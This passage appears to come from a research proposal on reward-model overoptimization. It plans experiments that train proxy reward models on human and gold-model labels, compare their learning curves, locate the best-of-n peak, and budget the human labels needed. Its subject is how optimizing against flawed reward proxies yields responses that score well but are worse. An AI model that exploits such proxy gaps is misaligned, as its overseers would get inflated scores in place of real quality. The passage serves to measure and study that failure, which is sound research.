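2. Label the other half with the gold model, once without noise and once by sampling from its calibrated probabilities.
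3. Train identical proxies on the human labels and on both sets of gold labels, using the same pairs in the same order, with dataset sizes from 500 to about 30,000 and several random seeds.
4. Compare the learning curves on held-out pairs with the same kind of labels, after correcting for noise in the test labels.

If noise is the only important difference, the human-label curve at D comparisons should match the noiseless curve at about 0.44D, and the threshold for human labels should be near 4,500 comparisons. A much higher threshold or a different exponent would show that gold labels are easier to learn for some other reason. Stiennon's sweep began at 8,000 comparisons, so it could not show a threshold near 4,500.

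The other half concerns the peak and does need people. Researchers would use the proxies trained on human labels and those trained on gold labels to select responses from the same pool, then have both people and the gold model score the selections. If the proxies trained on human labels peak earlier than the others under both sets of scores, the training labels are responsible. If the same proxy peaks earlier in the human scores than in the gold model's, the gold model's scores are missing errors.

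Two kinds of training labels, four proxy sizes and eight values of n give 64 points for people to judge. At 2,500 comparisons per point, this requires 160,000 labels, or $48,000 at AlpacaFarm's price. If the gold model matches 70% of human verdicts, its correlation with them is about 0.4, and combining the verdicts with gold scores for the same responses would reduce the number of labels needed by only about 16%.

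The proxies should be poor enough that overoptimization sets in quickly, or the fall in score will be too small to detect. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n peaks at about 25 samples with a score of 0.45 and falls to 0.28 at 1,000 samples. The win rate drops by about four percentage points, which is three standard errors with 2,500 comparisons at each sample count.

Before collecting human verdicts, the researchers should fit the law to the runs that use gold labels and a gold judge, and publish the predicted peak for each proxy size. They should also have a smaller group of careful judges discuss a sample of the pairs. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. If the careful judges prefer less optimized responses than the ordinary labelers, the difference would give a first estimate of the overoptimization that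 goes undetected with both gold models and ordinary human labels.
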